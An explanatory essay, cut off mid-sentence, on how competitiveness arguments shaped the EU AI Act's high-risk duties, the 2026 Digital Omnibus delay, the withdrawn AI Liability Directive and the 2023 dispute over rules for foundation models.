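# How competitiveness arguments changed AI safety rules in the EU and other jurisdictions behind the AI frontier

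## The EU AI Act, its timetable and what competitiveness framing means

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for the companies and public bodies that make or use AI systems, with heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. On 27 July 2026 a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its largest part. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had proposed the amendment as "simplification", its term for cutting the administrative costs of EU law, and had linked it to Europe's competitiveness. In the same years Britain, Canada and Australia shelved or softened AI laws of their own.

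### The tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. The 2024 text bans eight, including manipulation that leads people into seriously harmful decisions, scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public places to search for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The 2026 amendment added a ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

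The next class is high-risk systems, which providers may sell only after checks. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Annex I lists older EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product already needs an assessment by an outside body.

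A system on the Annex III list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

The duties at the third level concern disclosure. The maker of a chatbot must design it so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Makers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose little or no risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties on those at the lowest level.

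These levels classify AI by its use, which works badly for a model that can write code, summarise medical notes and rank job applicants. The Act therefore treats general-purpose models separately. All providers of these models must produce some documentation, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this second group if it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

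### A CV-screening tool under the high-risk rules

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shows the recruiter the best five. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a list of worked examples, classes such a tool as high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that files incoming CVs in a searchable database or schedules interviews is exempt. A program that helps applicants polish their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category because the employer has no control over it.

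The Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, places most duties on the provider, the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name. The employer is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

The provider starts with risk management (Article 9). It must identify how the tool could foreseeably harm health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a tool trained on a decade of hiring decisions that favoured men might mark women down. The provider must estimate such risks for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their files. It must then reduce the risks through design where technically feasible, and test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The provider must continue this process for as long as the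 tool is in use.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for bias. A company can hardly test whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority or disabled people without data on ethnicity or disability, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. The Act lets providers process such data for this purpose where no other data would do, under conditions that include strict access controls and deletion once they have corrected the bias.

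Before selling the tool, the provider must write a technical file showing how the tool meets each requirement, and keep the file for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form. The tool must automatically record its operation so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The provider also gives the employer instructions that state the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

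Human oversight (Article 14) depends partly on how the tool is designed. The person overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires that overseers be able to notice automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. An override button that busy recruiters never press would be a poor way to meet this duty, though the Act gives no test for telling good oversight from bad.

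The vendor of a CV tool then carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that the tool meets the requirements. Article 43 reserves outside assessors, known as notified bodies, for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need such an assessment. The CV vendor runs an internal control, signs a declaration of conformity that makes it responsible for compliance, and attaches the CE mark. It is therefore wrong to describe the Act as a licensing regime for most of Annex III, because vendors face internal work and legal exposure but do not need a regulator's permission. Self-assessment also limits the protection, since the company that profits from the tool decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

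Before sale, the provider must also register itself and the tool in an EU database. The original Act required this even of providers that had concluded their system was exempt from the high-risk class. After sale, the provider must monitor the tool's performance, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall the tool if it turns out not to comply. A substantial change to the tool requires a new assessment.

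The employer must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to exercise it, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend the tool and notify the authorities if it appears to present a risk. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but an ordinary private employer with a CV tool does not have to.

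### Why harmonised standards matter

These articles do not define "sufficiently representative" or set an acceptable error rate. This vagueness is deliberate. Since 1985, as the European Ombudsman explains, EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they set up a joint committee in June 2021 with experts from industry, academia and civil society, and the Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. A finished standard takes legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official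 Journal.

From that point, a company that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats its product as compliant unless an authority proves otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them must explain how else it meets the requirements. The presumption makes a considerable difference to a small vendor, which can buy the standard and follow it instead of paying lawyers and engineers to interpret the statute and hoping that the regulator agrees with them.

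The absence of a standard hurts some companies more than others. The CV vendor can still assess itself and sell its tool, though with less certainty that it complies. A maker of biometric systems can no longer assess itself and must hire a notified body. Some manufacturers of regulated products may skip outside assessment only if they have applied standards covering every requirement, or common specifications, which the Commission may adopt as a substitute when the standards bodies miss their deadline. The FAQ gave 2026 as the date for the first harmonised standards, the same year the Annex III duties were originally due.

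### The original timetable

The Act took effect in stages. The first version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave four dates.

| Original date | What was due to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the bans, and a duty to ensure that staff know enough about the AI they use ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; national authorities, penalties and EU-level supervisory bodies |
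| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems; transparency duties; support for innovation; the start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

*Article 113*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's reprint of the clause, gives 2 August 2026 as the general application date and the other dates as exceptions. The amendment moved the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, and the European Commission has since revised its timeline to match.

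When the Commission proposed its amendment in November 2025, the Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models applied, but its high-risk duties did not. Some companies had presumably spent money preparing for those duties. However, no vendor of CV tools had yet had to comply with them, so figures for what the high-risk regime cost European business were forecasts.

### How the EU makes and amends a law

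An EU regulation directly binds companies in all member states. The Commission proposes it, and the elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers each settle a position. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a common text in meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, the negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Amending a regulation requires the same procedure, so the Commission cannot suspend a date set in law by making an announcement. An omnibus is a bill that changes several existing laws at once. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and regulations on civil aviation and machinery.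 It took eight months from proposal to publication, compared with more than three years for the AI Act, and came into force six days before the Annex III duties would have applied.

### What competitiveness framing means

Framing an issue means emphasizing some of its features over others so that a particular diagnosis and remedy seem natural, which can be done without saying anything false. For example, a duty to test hiring software for bias can be described as protection for applicants or as an expense that a rival in another country does not have. Competitiveness framing presents AI rules mainly as a cost in an economic race with other countries, so that lighter or later rules look like the remedy.

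EU documents use "competitiveness" both when they present rules as a means of competing and when they propose to lighten them, so the word alone does not identify the frame. The AI Act directs those who write its standards to promote the competitiveness and growth of the EU market, and the European Commission's FAQ presents the standards as a help to developers who want to compete. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) instead starts from a programme to strengthen competitiveness and "lighten the regulatory burdens on people, businesses and administrations".

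Even so, the specific problems the memorandum describes are practical. Member states were late in naming authorities and assessment bodies, and standards and guidance were missing. The opening recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attribute a heavier burden than expected to similar delays. The official record thus gives two separate reasons for changing the Act, competitiveness and delays in implementation. A late standard is a good reason to delay a duty until the standard is ready, but it isn't evidence that the duty makes Europe poorer.

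People who argue from competitiveness often treat three claims as one, though each needs separate evidence. The easiest to accept is that AI rules cost money, since testing, documentation and monitoring take staff time. The size of the cost is harder to establish, because a careful vendor would do some of this work without a law, and only the extra work is a cost of the Act.

The claim that such costs explain why Europe trails in AI is a much larger one. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, quotes the best-known authority on this side, the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. In the quoted passage, excessive regulatory burden "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies", which is a much weaker claim than that it accounts for the gap. Establishing the stronger claim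 would require weighing regulation against other possible causes, such as investment capital, computing power, energy prices and a fragmented market. Duties that had not yet applied could have held companies back only by anticipation, for instance if a firm dropped a product because of rules it expected. That is possible, and older data protection laws may have added to the effect, but it needs evidence. The scholars Niestadt cites disagree about the direction of the effect. Luca Holst and colleagues find that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, while Karin Väyrynen and colleagues describe the Act as "guardrails, not barriers" and expect legal clarity to make innovators more confident.

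Even if the costs did contribute to the lag, lighter rules would not necessarily close it. Foreign companies that sell in the EU must obey the Act too, so relaxing it cuts their costs as well as those of their European rivals. And if the lag has several causes, removing one may change little. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms and called the omnibus a step forward, made roughly this point in a statement that Niestadt quotes: "simplification alone will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies".

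One can also favour a delay without having a view on why Europe lags. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted the dates for the high-risk rules to depend on when standards and official guidance were ready. It argued that small firms need these before they can comply, which would be equally true in a country that led the world in AI.

### Jurisdictions behind the frontier

A jurisdiction behind the frontier is a country or bloc whose companies do not build the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers make the strongest models with downloadable weights. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan and Brazil are all behind the frontier by this definition. The definition does not measure the quality of a country's research or how widely its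 people use AI, and it covers very different cases. France, for example, has a substantial developer, Mistral. Britain is the hardest to place because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

Governments behind the AI frontier have to deal with risks that originate elsewhere. A model built in California may give dangerous medical advice in Madrid or help someone attack a hospital network in Toronto, while the engineers who trained it and the regulator with the most direct authority over them are in another country. These governments do control access to their own markets, and the AI Act uses that control. It requires a non-EU provider of a high-risk system, or of most general-purpose models, to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. The representative keeps the compliance documents available for ten years and answers to the authorities.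 The Act can also apply to foreign users of AI. The law firm Faegre Drinker warns that an American or British company that uses a recruitment tool to assess candidates in the EU may be directly subject to the rules. But a developer can withhold a product from a market whose rules it finds too demanding, and a law on sales does little to stop criminals who run a model from abroad.

The burden of the rules also falls on different companies at different levels. If a small European firm builds the CV tool on an American general-purpose model, the American developer owes the duties for general-purpose models. The European firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it is responsible for everything from risk management to monitoring after sale, even though it did not make the product's central component and cannot fully inspect it. The employers who use the tool are mostly European as well.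 Broadly, then, the rules for general-purpose models bind foreign developers and the rules for high-risk systems bind European firms, although large foreign vendors that sell hiring software in Europe owe the same high-risk duties.

The competitiveness argument is therefore stronger against the high-risk duties than against the duties for the most capable models, because European companies pay much of the cost of the former and mostly do not pay for the latter. Firms like the CV vendor may even gain from the latter, because the Act requires makers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. A small firm would have little chance of getting that information by bargaining.

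## From trust as an advantage to rules as a burden, 2020 to June 2025

The European Commission originally expected the high-risk duties to help European companies sell AI. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020), a discussion paper that led to the AI Act, explained why. Competitiveness was already part of the case for regulation, and the Commission introduced its plans "against a background of fierce global competition". Five years later, it was still worried about competitiveness but had come to treat rules mainly as a burden to reduce.

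### Trust as a selling point

The Commission wanted to overcome people's reluctance to use AI. A job applicant who cannot find out why software rejected her has little reason to trust it, and an employer who does not know what the law requires may put off buying such software. The Commission expected clear rules to reassure both, so that more people and companies would use AI and AI firms would have a bigger home market. It called AI's trustworthiness "a prerequisite for its uptake" and named lack of trust as a main obstacle, alongside shortages of investment and skills.

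The Commission thought this would suit European firms in particular. It admitted Europe was weak in consumer platforms, but Europe made more than a quarter of all industrial and professional service robots, and its manufacturers had long experience of building safe aircraft, cars and medical equipment. A hospital that buys diagnostic software presumably cares more about proof of reliability than someone who downloads a photo app. If AI sales shifted towards such buyers, firms used to safety rules would have an advantage.

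A simpler economic argument for common rules was also available. A vendor that sells in several countries would rather learn one set of rules than many, even if the rules do nothing for public trust. Member states had begun to act separately. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification.

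The trust argument was less well supported. The Commission gave no figure or reference for its claim that distrust was holding AI back, although it did cite sources for its investment figures of about €3.2 billion in Europe in 2016, against €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. It also did not explain why Europeans reassured by the law would buy European products. An American vendor can meet the same requirements and display the same CE mark, and may have more money to spend on compliance.

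The Commission repeated the argument when it proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its accompanying policy paper, *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), predicted that the law would earn people's trust and so "foster the uptake of AI across Europe and boost Europe's competitiveness". The Commission also promised there to intervene only where strictly necessary and to minimise the burden on companies, so it knew that the rules would impose some burden.

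The Commission also hoped that other countries would copy its rules. In the announcement, republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles in *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, called trust "a must, not a nice to have" and said that setting the standards would help the EU stay competitive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford told Fortune (2021) that the Commission wanted the law to have a global impact and did not want European companies to be at a disadvantage against American and Chinese ones. If foreign firms had to meet the same standards, European firms would not be the only ones paying to comply. However, this depended on other large markets adopting similar rules, or on foreign firms choosing to follow European rules everywhere.

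National governments had asked for legislation too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the bill, cites conclusions of the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. In 2017 the leaders called for a "sense of urgency" about trends such as AI, and for a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. In October 2020 they asked for a clear definition of which AI applications should count as high-risk.

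From the day the Act was proposed, critics argued that it would make the EU less competitive. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that it was "a damaging blow" to the goal of making the EU a global AI leader. The argument came up again during the negotiations, most sharply in a 2023 dispute over rules for the models behind chatbots, but the law still passed.

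### What Draghi wrote about AI and regulation

On 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness*, the report Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested. It covers the whole economy, from energy to defence. In the chapter on digital technology, Draghi described the EU as far behind in AI on almost every financial measure.

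| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of global funding for leading AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Share of research spending by leading software and internet companies | 7% | 71% | 15% |

American developers had also produced 73% of the foundation models released since 2017. Only 11% of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. Draghi attributed Europe's weakness in AI, cloud computing and quantum technology to three main problems: too little capital for growing firms, too few skilled people, and a market divided by national borders. The first two have little to do with the AI Act. The EU produces 845 science and engineering graduates a year per million inhabitants, compared with 1,106 in the United States, and many of the best leave for higher salaries. Regulation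 contributed to the third problem, mainly because rules differ between member states.

Draghi called the ambitions of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "commendable" but warned that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hold back European AI companies. He added that uncertainty might keep these companies out of early innovations and that researchers would face higher burdens. He described an "unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards imposed in advance and lighter rules that promote investment. By contrast, the White Paper had presented safeguards as a way to attract investment.

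Yet Draghi also wanted the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". Both statements can be true if much of the cost comes from duplication, such as describing the same dataset to two regulators on two different forms. Removing this duplication sacrifices little protection. But it is a much smaller reform than the phrase "unavoidable trade-off" suggests, and it would not help a company whose main expense is the testing itself.

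The evidence in Draghi's report bears only indirectly on the AI Act. Draghi gave no estimate of the Act's cost and could hardly have measured it, since none of its duties yet applied. His three cases in the chapter on regulation were sustainability reporting, packaging waste and the GDPR. The GDPR is the closest of these to AI, and according to the report, complying with it costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 and large organisations up to €10 million.

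These are upper limits, and the notes to the report contain lower figures. In a PwC survey, 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. Another estimate gives an average of about €1.3 million for large EU companies, plus €1.1 million a year to maintain compliance. A company might still consider that a lot of money, but it is far less than €10 million.

The better evidence comes from a 2024 study by Mert Demirer and colleagues, which Draghi cited. They found that after the GDPR, EU companies stored 26% less data and processed 15% less than comparable American ones. This measures what firms did, whereas most of the other figures record what firms planned to spend or how they felt about regulation. The result is still hard to interpret, because a privacy law is supposed to make companies keep less personal data, so some of the reduction was intended. The study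 also does not show how many AI products Europe lost as a result, and the AI Act's high-risk duties cover far fewer companies than the GDPR does.

Draghi also reported that the EU passed around 13,000 acts between 2019 and 2024, while the United States passed around 3,500 federal laws and 2,000 resolutions. But only 515 of the EU acts were ordinary legislation, and 5,713 were implementing acts, which fill in technical details. In the United States, federal agencies write most rules of that kind, and the American total excludes them. Draghi acknowledged that differences between the legal systems prevent a direct comparison, and that assessments of net cost hardly consider the benefits of regulation, which are harder to quantify.

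### What Draghi recommended and how others read it

Most of what Draghi proposed for AI would cost public money or require governments to coordinate. He wanted more computing capacity in Europe's public supercomputing centres, access to it for small firms in exchange for a share of their future returns, and funding for AI models in ten industries, including car-making, energy and healthcare. The European Parliamentary Research Service's (2025) summary of the digital proposals begins with connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics, and covers simpler rules later.

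On regulation, Draghi wanted member states to coordinate their "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. He also wanted the GDPR to be applied more simply and uniformly, especially for small firms, and its overlaps with the AI Act to be removed. He recommended reviewing the main AI rules regularly, for instance every three years, because the technology could quickly make them obsolete.

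The report did not call for repealing or pausing the AI Act. It came closest in the chapter on regulation, where Draghi urged the Commission to postpone "initiatives" that were particularly problematic for competitiveness or disproportionately affected small firms. He did not name the AI Act there, and he did not call for a pause in its high-risk rules until a year later, in a speech in September 2025.

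Draghi was blunter in person. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported that he directed his sharpest criticism at the GDPR and the AI Act, legislation that "we have given ourselves". Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, went further. It cited his figures of about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and concluded that the EU's approach to regulating technology harms its companies more than it helps them. Draghi's evidence does not establish that, because he listed several barriers to growth without estimating how much each mattered, and he did not weigh the costs of the rules against their benefits.

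Vestager continued to defend the earlier view. In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *In Europe, You Cannot Be So Big That You're Above The Law* (2024), an interview published in October, the interviewer raised French President Emmanuel Macron's complaint that Europe had over-regulated and under-invested. Vestager answered that she did not know how he measured that. She said the AI Act aimed to create trust so that people could use AI in situations critical to them, which "helps create a market". She left office on 1 December 2024, when a new Commission, again under von der Leyen, took over.

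### The targets of 25% and 35%

The new Commission turned Draghi's recommendations into a work plan within two months of taking office. The European Commission's *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025), dated 29 January, covers innovation, decarbonisation and economic security, and makes simpler rules a task for every policy area. Its AI measures were mostly about investment and adoption. Euronews (2025) reported that von der Leyen complained that only one in seven businesses used AI and promised a strategy to change that. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, taking both the idea and the title from Draghi, and was already preparing "AI factories", where companies can train models.

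The Compass also set numerical targets, which the Commission repeated in February in its simplification plan, *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025). By the end of its term in 2029, the Commission wanted administrative burdens to fall by a quarter or more for companies in general, and by 35% or more for small and medium-sized ones. An earlier 25% target had covered only the cost of reporting to authorities. Draghi had asked the Commission to meet that target in full and to go up to 50% for small firms. The new target for small firms was lower than he had suggested but covered a wider range of costs.

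The European Commission's factsheet *Making Europe simpler and faster* (2025) gives the 25% target as €37.5 billion a year. That implies total administrative costs of €150 billion a year, the same as a 2014 estimate cited by Draghi, and equal to 1.3% of the EU's economic output according to that estimate. The total covers all EU law, so the target did not commit the Commission to changing the AI Act. Duties that had not yet started added nothing to existing costs, so trimming them could only prevent a future increase.

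The choice to target administrative costs matters for safety rules. Draghi's report, following the Commission's guidelines, separates these costs from "adjustment costs", which arise when a company changes its products or practices to meet new requirements. For the vendor of a CV-screening tool, registering the tool in the EU database and keeping the technical file are administrative costs, while retraining the model because it marks women down is an adjustment cost. The Commission can therefore meet the target by cutting paperwork, and weakening the substance of a rule does not directly count towards it. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders often rely on the paperwork to find out whether the vendor of a high-risk AI system did the testing. The target also has no matching safeguard, such as a limit on how much harm may result from a cut.

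The Commission planned at least five omnibus bills for 2025, including a digital package. The first bills concerned sustainability, and one of them gave critics of the AI Act's timetable a useful precedent. In late February the Commission proposed to postpone companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their supply chains, a measure known in Brussels as "stopping the clock". Parliament and the Council, which had passed the original laws only a few years before, adopted the postponement in April, less than two months after the proposal.

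National leaders supported the programme. At the March 2025 European Council they endorsed the 25% and 35% targets and pressed for quick adoption of the sustainability delay, and in June they again called for more simplification. In 2020 the European Council had asked for a definition of high-risk AI. Many of its members had changed by 2025, and the leaders had not disowned the AI Act, but their instructions to the Commission were now about reducing the burden of EU law in general.

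The change was slower in AI policy itself. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 was again mainly about investment, including up to five "gigafactories" for training the largest models. The Commission also promised a service desk to answer companies' questions about the AI Act, and asked businesses where uncertainty about the rules was holding them back. It left the Act's deadlines unchanged at this stage.

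### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission did give up one AI bill during these months, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it intended to withdraw the directive, which was meant for people seeking compensation for harm they had already suffered, whereas the Act sets out what companies must do before and after they sell a system.

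It addressed a problem of proof. In most European legal systems, a person who claims damages has to show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This is difficult when the decision came from a model that the claimant cannot inspect. The Commission had warned in the 2020 White Paper that injured people might lack effective access to "the evidence that is necessary to build a case". In 2021 it promised legislation on liability to complement the AI Act.

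According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, the proposal had two main tools: courts could order AI providers to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions they would presume that a fault had caused the harm. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have simplified.

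Suppose a woman suspects a CV-screening tool of marking down female applicants. She would first ask the vendor for information about it. If the vendor refused, she could go to court with enough facts to make her claim plausible, for instance that the employer had shortlisted almost no women. The court could then order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, such as the tool's technical file and test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the vendor ignored the order, the court would presume that it had broken the duty in question.

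If the file showed that the vendor had never examined its training data for bias, as Article 10 of the AI Act requires, the woman would still have to show that the tool's score led to her rejection and that the missing check had probably influenced the score. She would not have to prove exactly how, because the court would presume the link. The vendor could rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that she lacked a required qualification and would have received the same score anyway. National law would determine whether she got any money, and how much. The directive created no new right to compensation and only made existing claims easier to prove.

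It would also have given individuals a use for the records that the AI Act requires. Regulators can demand a technical file under the Act, but a regulator with a small staff will not look at every rejected job application. Private claims could have uncovered some failures that regulators miss.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

Opponents of the bill argued that the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, already did enough. The law firm Reed Smith wrote that the directive and ordinary civil law together should be enough, because the directive also covers software. In one respect the directive is more favourable to victims than the withdrawn bill, since they have to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. It also has its own rules on disclosure of evidence and presumptions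 for technically complex cases. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software may therefore do better under the directive than under the withdrawn bill. The directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

But the revised directive compensates victims only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. The woman with the rejected application gets nothing from it, and neither does someone wrongly denied a loan by a credit-scoring system. The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while national law still governs claims against an employer or hospital for carelessly using a system that is not defective.

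Other laws fill part of this gap. EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination. But rejected applicants have difficulty getting those facts, and the disclosure rule would have helped them do so. The uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education, are mostly ones where AI does this kind of harm. So the withdrawal left the largest gap where the AI Act was supposed to protect fundamental rights.

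### The reasons and the objections

The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the bill, and it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. There was some truth in this, since the bill had made no significant progress between 2022 and March 2025, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the bill's prospects had not looked good before then either.

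Still, the decision came as a surprise, as Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) reported. As recently as July 2024, the Commission had sent Parliament and the Council an updated version of the bill, which matched the final AI Act and gave more responsibility to companies that use AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. That same month Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the bill, acknowledged that it overlapped with the product liability rules but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify going ahead.

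Voss called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and argued that differing national rules would leave companies and victims uncertain and benefit large technology firms. His argument was partly about competitiveness, since a small firm that sells in several countries has the most to gain from a single set of liability rules. Consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission to prepare new legislation. Parliament was divided, and some members considered the bill premature or unnecessary. In March a Commission official told lawmakers that a final decision would come by August, and the Commission formally withdrew the bill in October.

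It is hard to say how far competitiveness drove the decision. The official explanation contains no economic claim. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions both the lack of agreement and the technology industry's push for simpler rules. The Commission dropped 37 proposals in the same work programme and presented it alongside its plan for simplification, which made a stalled bill easier to abandon. Most plausibly, deadlock made the bill vulnerable and the new priorities removed the Commission's reason to rescue it. The directive had never become law, so no one lost an existing right. But the Commission had once counted compensation for victims among the reasons people would trust AI, and it now gave up its only bill on the subject without a replacement ready.

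### Poland and the Czech Republic ask for a delay

In June 2025 Poland and the Czech Republic became the first governments to ask for a delay to the AI Act itself. Poland's request mattered more because Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council until the end of that month and so chaired the meetings of national ministers.

There was a good practical case for delaying the high-risk duties for Annex III systems. The duties were fourteen months away, and the harmonised standards for them did not exist. Vendors need time to redesign and test their products after reading a standard, so one that arrived just before the deadline would have been little use. Even governments that liked the Act could make this argument, so a delay was much easier to request than a repeal. The argument did not apply to the bans, which were already in force, or to the duties for general-purpose models, which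 were due in August 2025 and did not depend on the missing standards.

The two governments could not change the dates themselves, and at the end of June 2025 the Commission had not proposed an amendment.

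## Rules for the most capable models, 2023 to 2026

When Poland and the Czech Republic asked for a delay in June 2025, the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models were weeks away. They took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned, and the Digital Omnibus did not change their dates. This part of the Act is the most directly concerned with catastrophic risk, because it covers models that might help someone build a biological weapon or that people might lose control of. The duties were almost dropped from the bill in late 2023, when opponents argued against them on competitiveness grounds.

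### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 bill contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 Parliament added duties for "foundation models", then the usual name for large models on which other products are built. Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the talks progressed on this basis until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their own AI companies.

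The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper. Euractiv (2023), a Brussels news site that had seen the paper, reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, which they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have had to write a model card explaining each model's functions, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Table.Media reported that the governments did not want to introduce untested norms.

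Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises the three countries' main argument, that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. This argument fits a CV-screening tool, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but it fits poorly for a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, because that capability is itself dangerous and the developer can't control what every user does with it. The argument also leaves a small company that builds on someone else's model responsible for risks it can't test for.

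Mistral and Aleph Alpha were at the centre of the dispute. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral in Paris earlier that year, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced about $500 million in funding in November 2023, with German companies such as Bosch and SAP among the backers. The French and German governments hoped these firms would become European alternatives to OpenAI. The governments were reasonably worried that applying the same rule to everyone could favour incumbents, because a young company has fewer staff and less revenue over which to spread the fixed cost of compliance.

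That is a reason to exempt small developers or weaker models, but it does not require giving up binding rules for the strongest ones. By late November the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, weakened the regulation overall. In a letter on 28 November, AI researchers warned the German government against dropping foundation models from the Act.

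The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 kept binding safety duties for the most capable models, which the law would identify mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Codes became an optional way to show compliance with these duties, which carry fines. The Commission said at the time that the computation threshold would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. No European model was known to exceed it, so France and Germany got much of what they wanted for their companies, at least for a while. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of Parliament then questioned how far Mistral's lobbying had served European independence.

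### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Nobody can measure such a risk directly before a model exists, so the Act uses a proxy, the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the figure as

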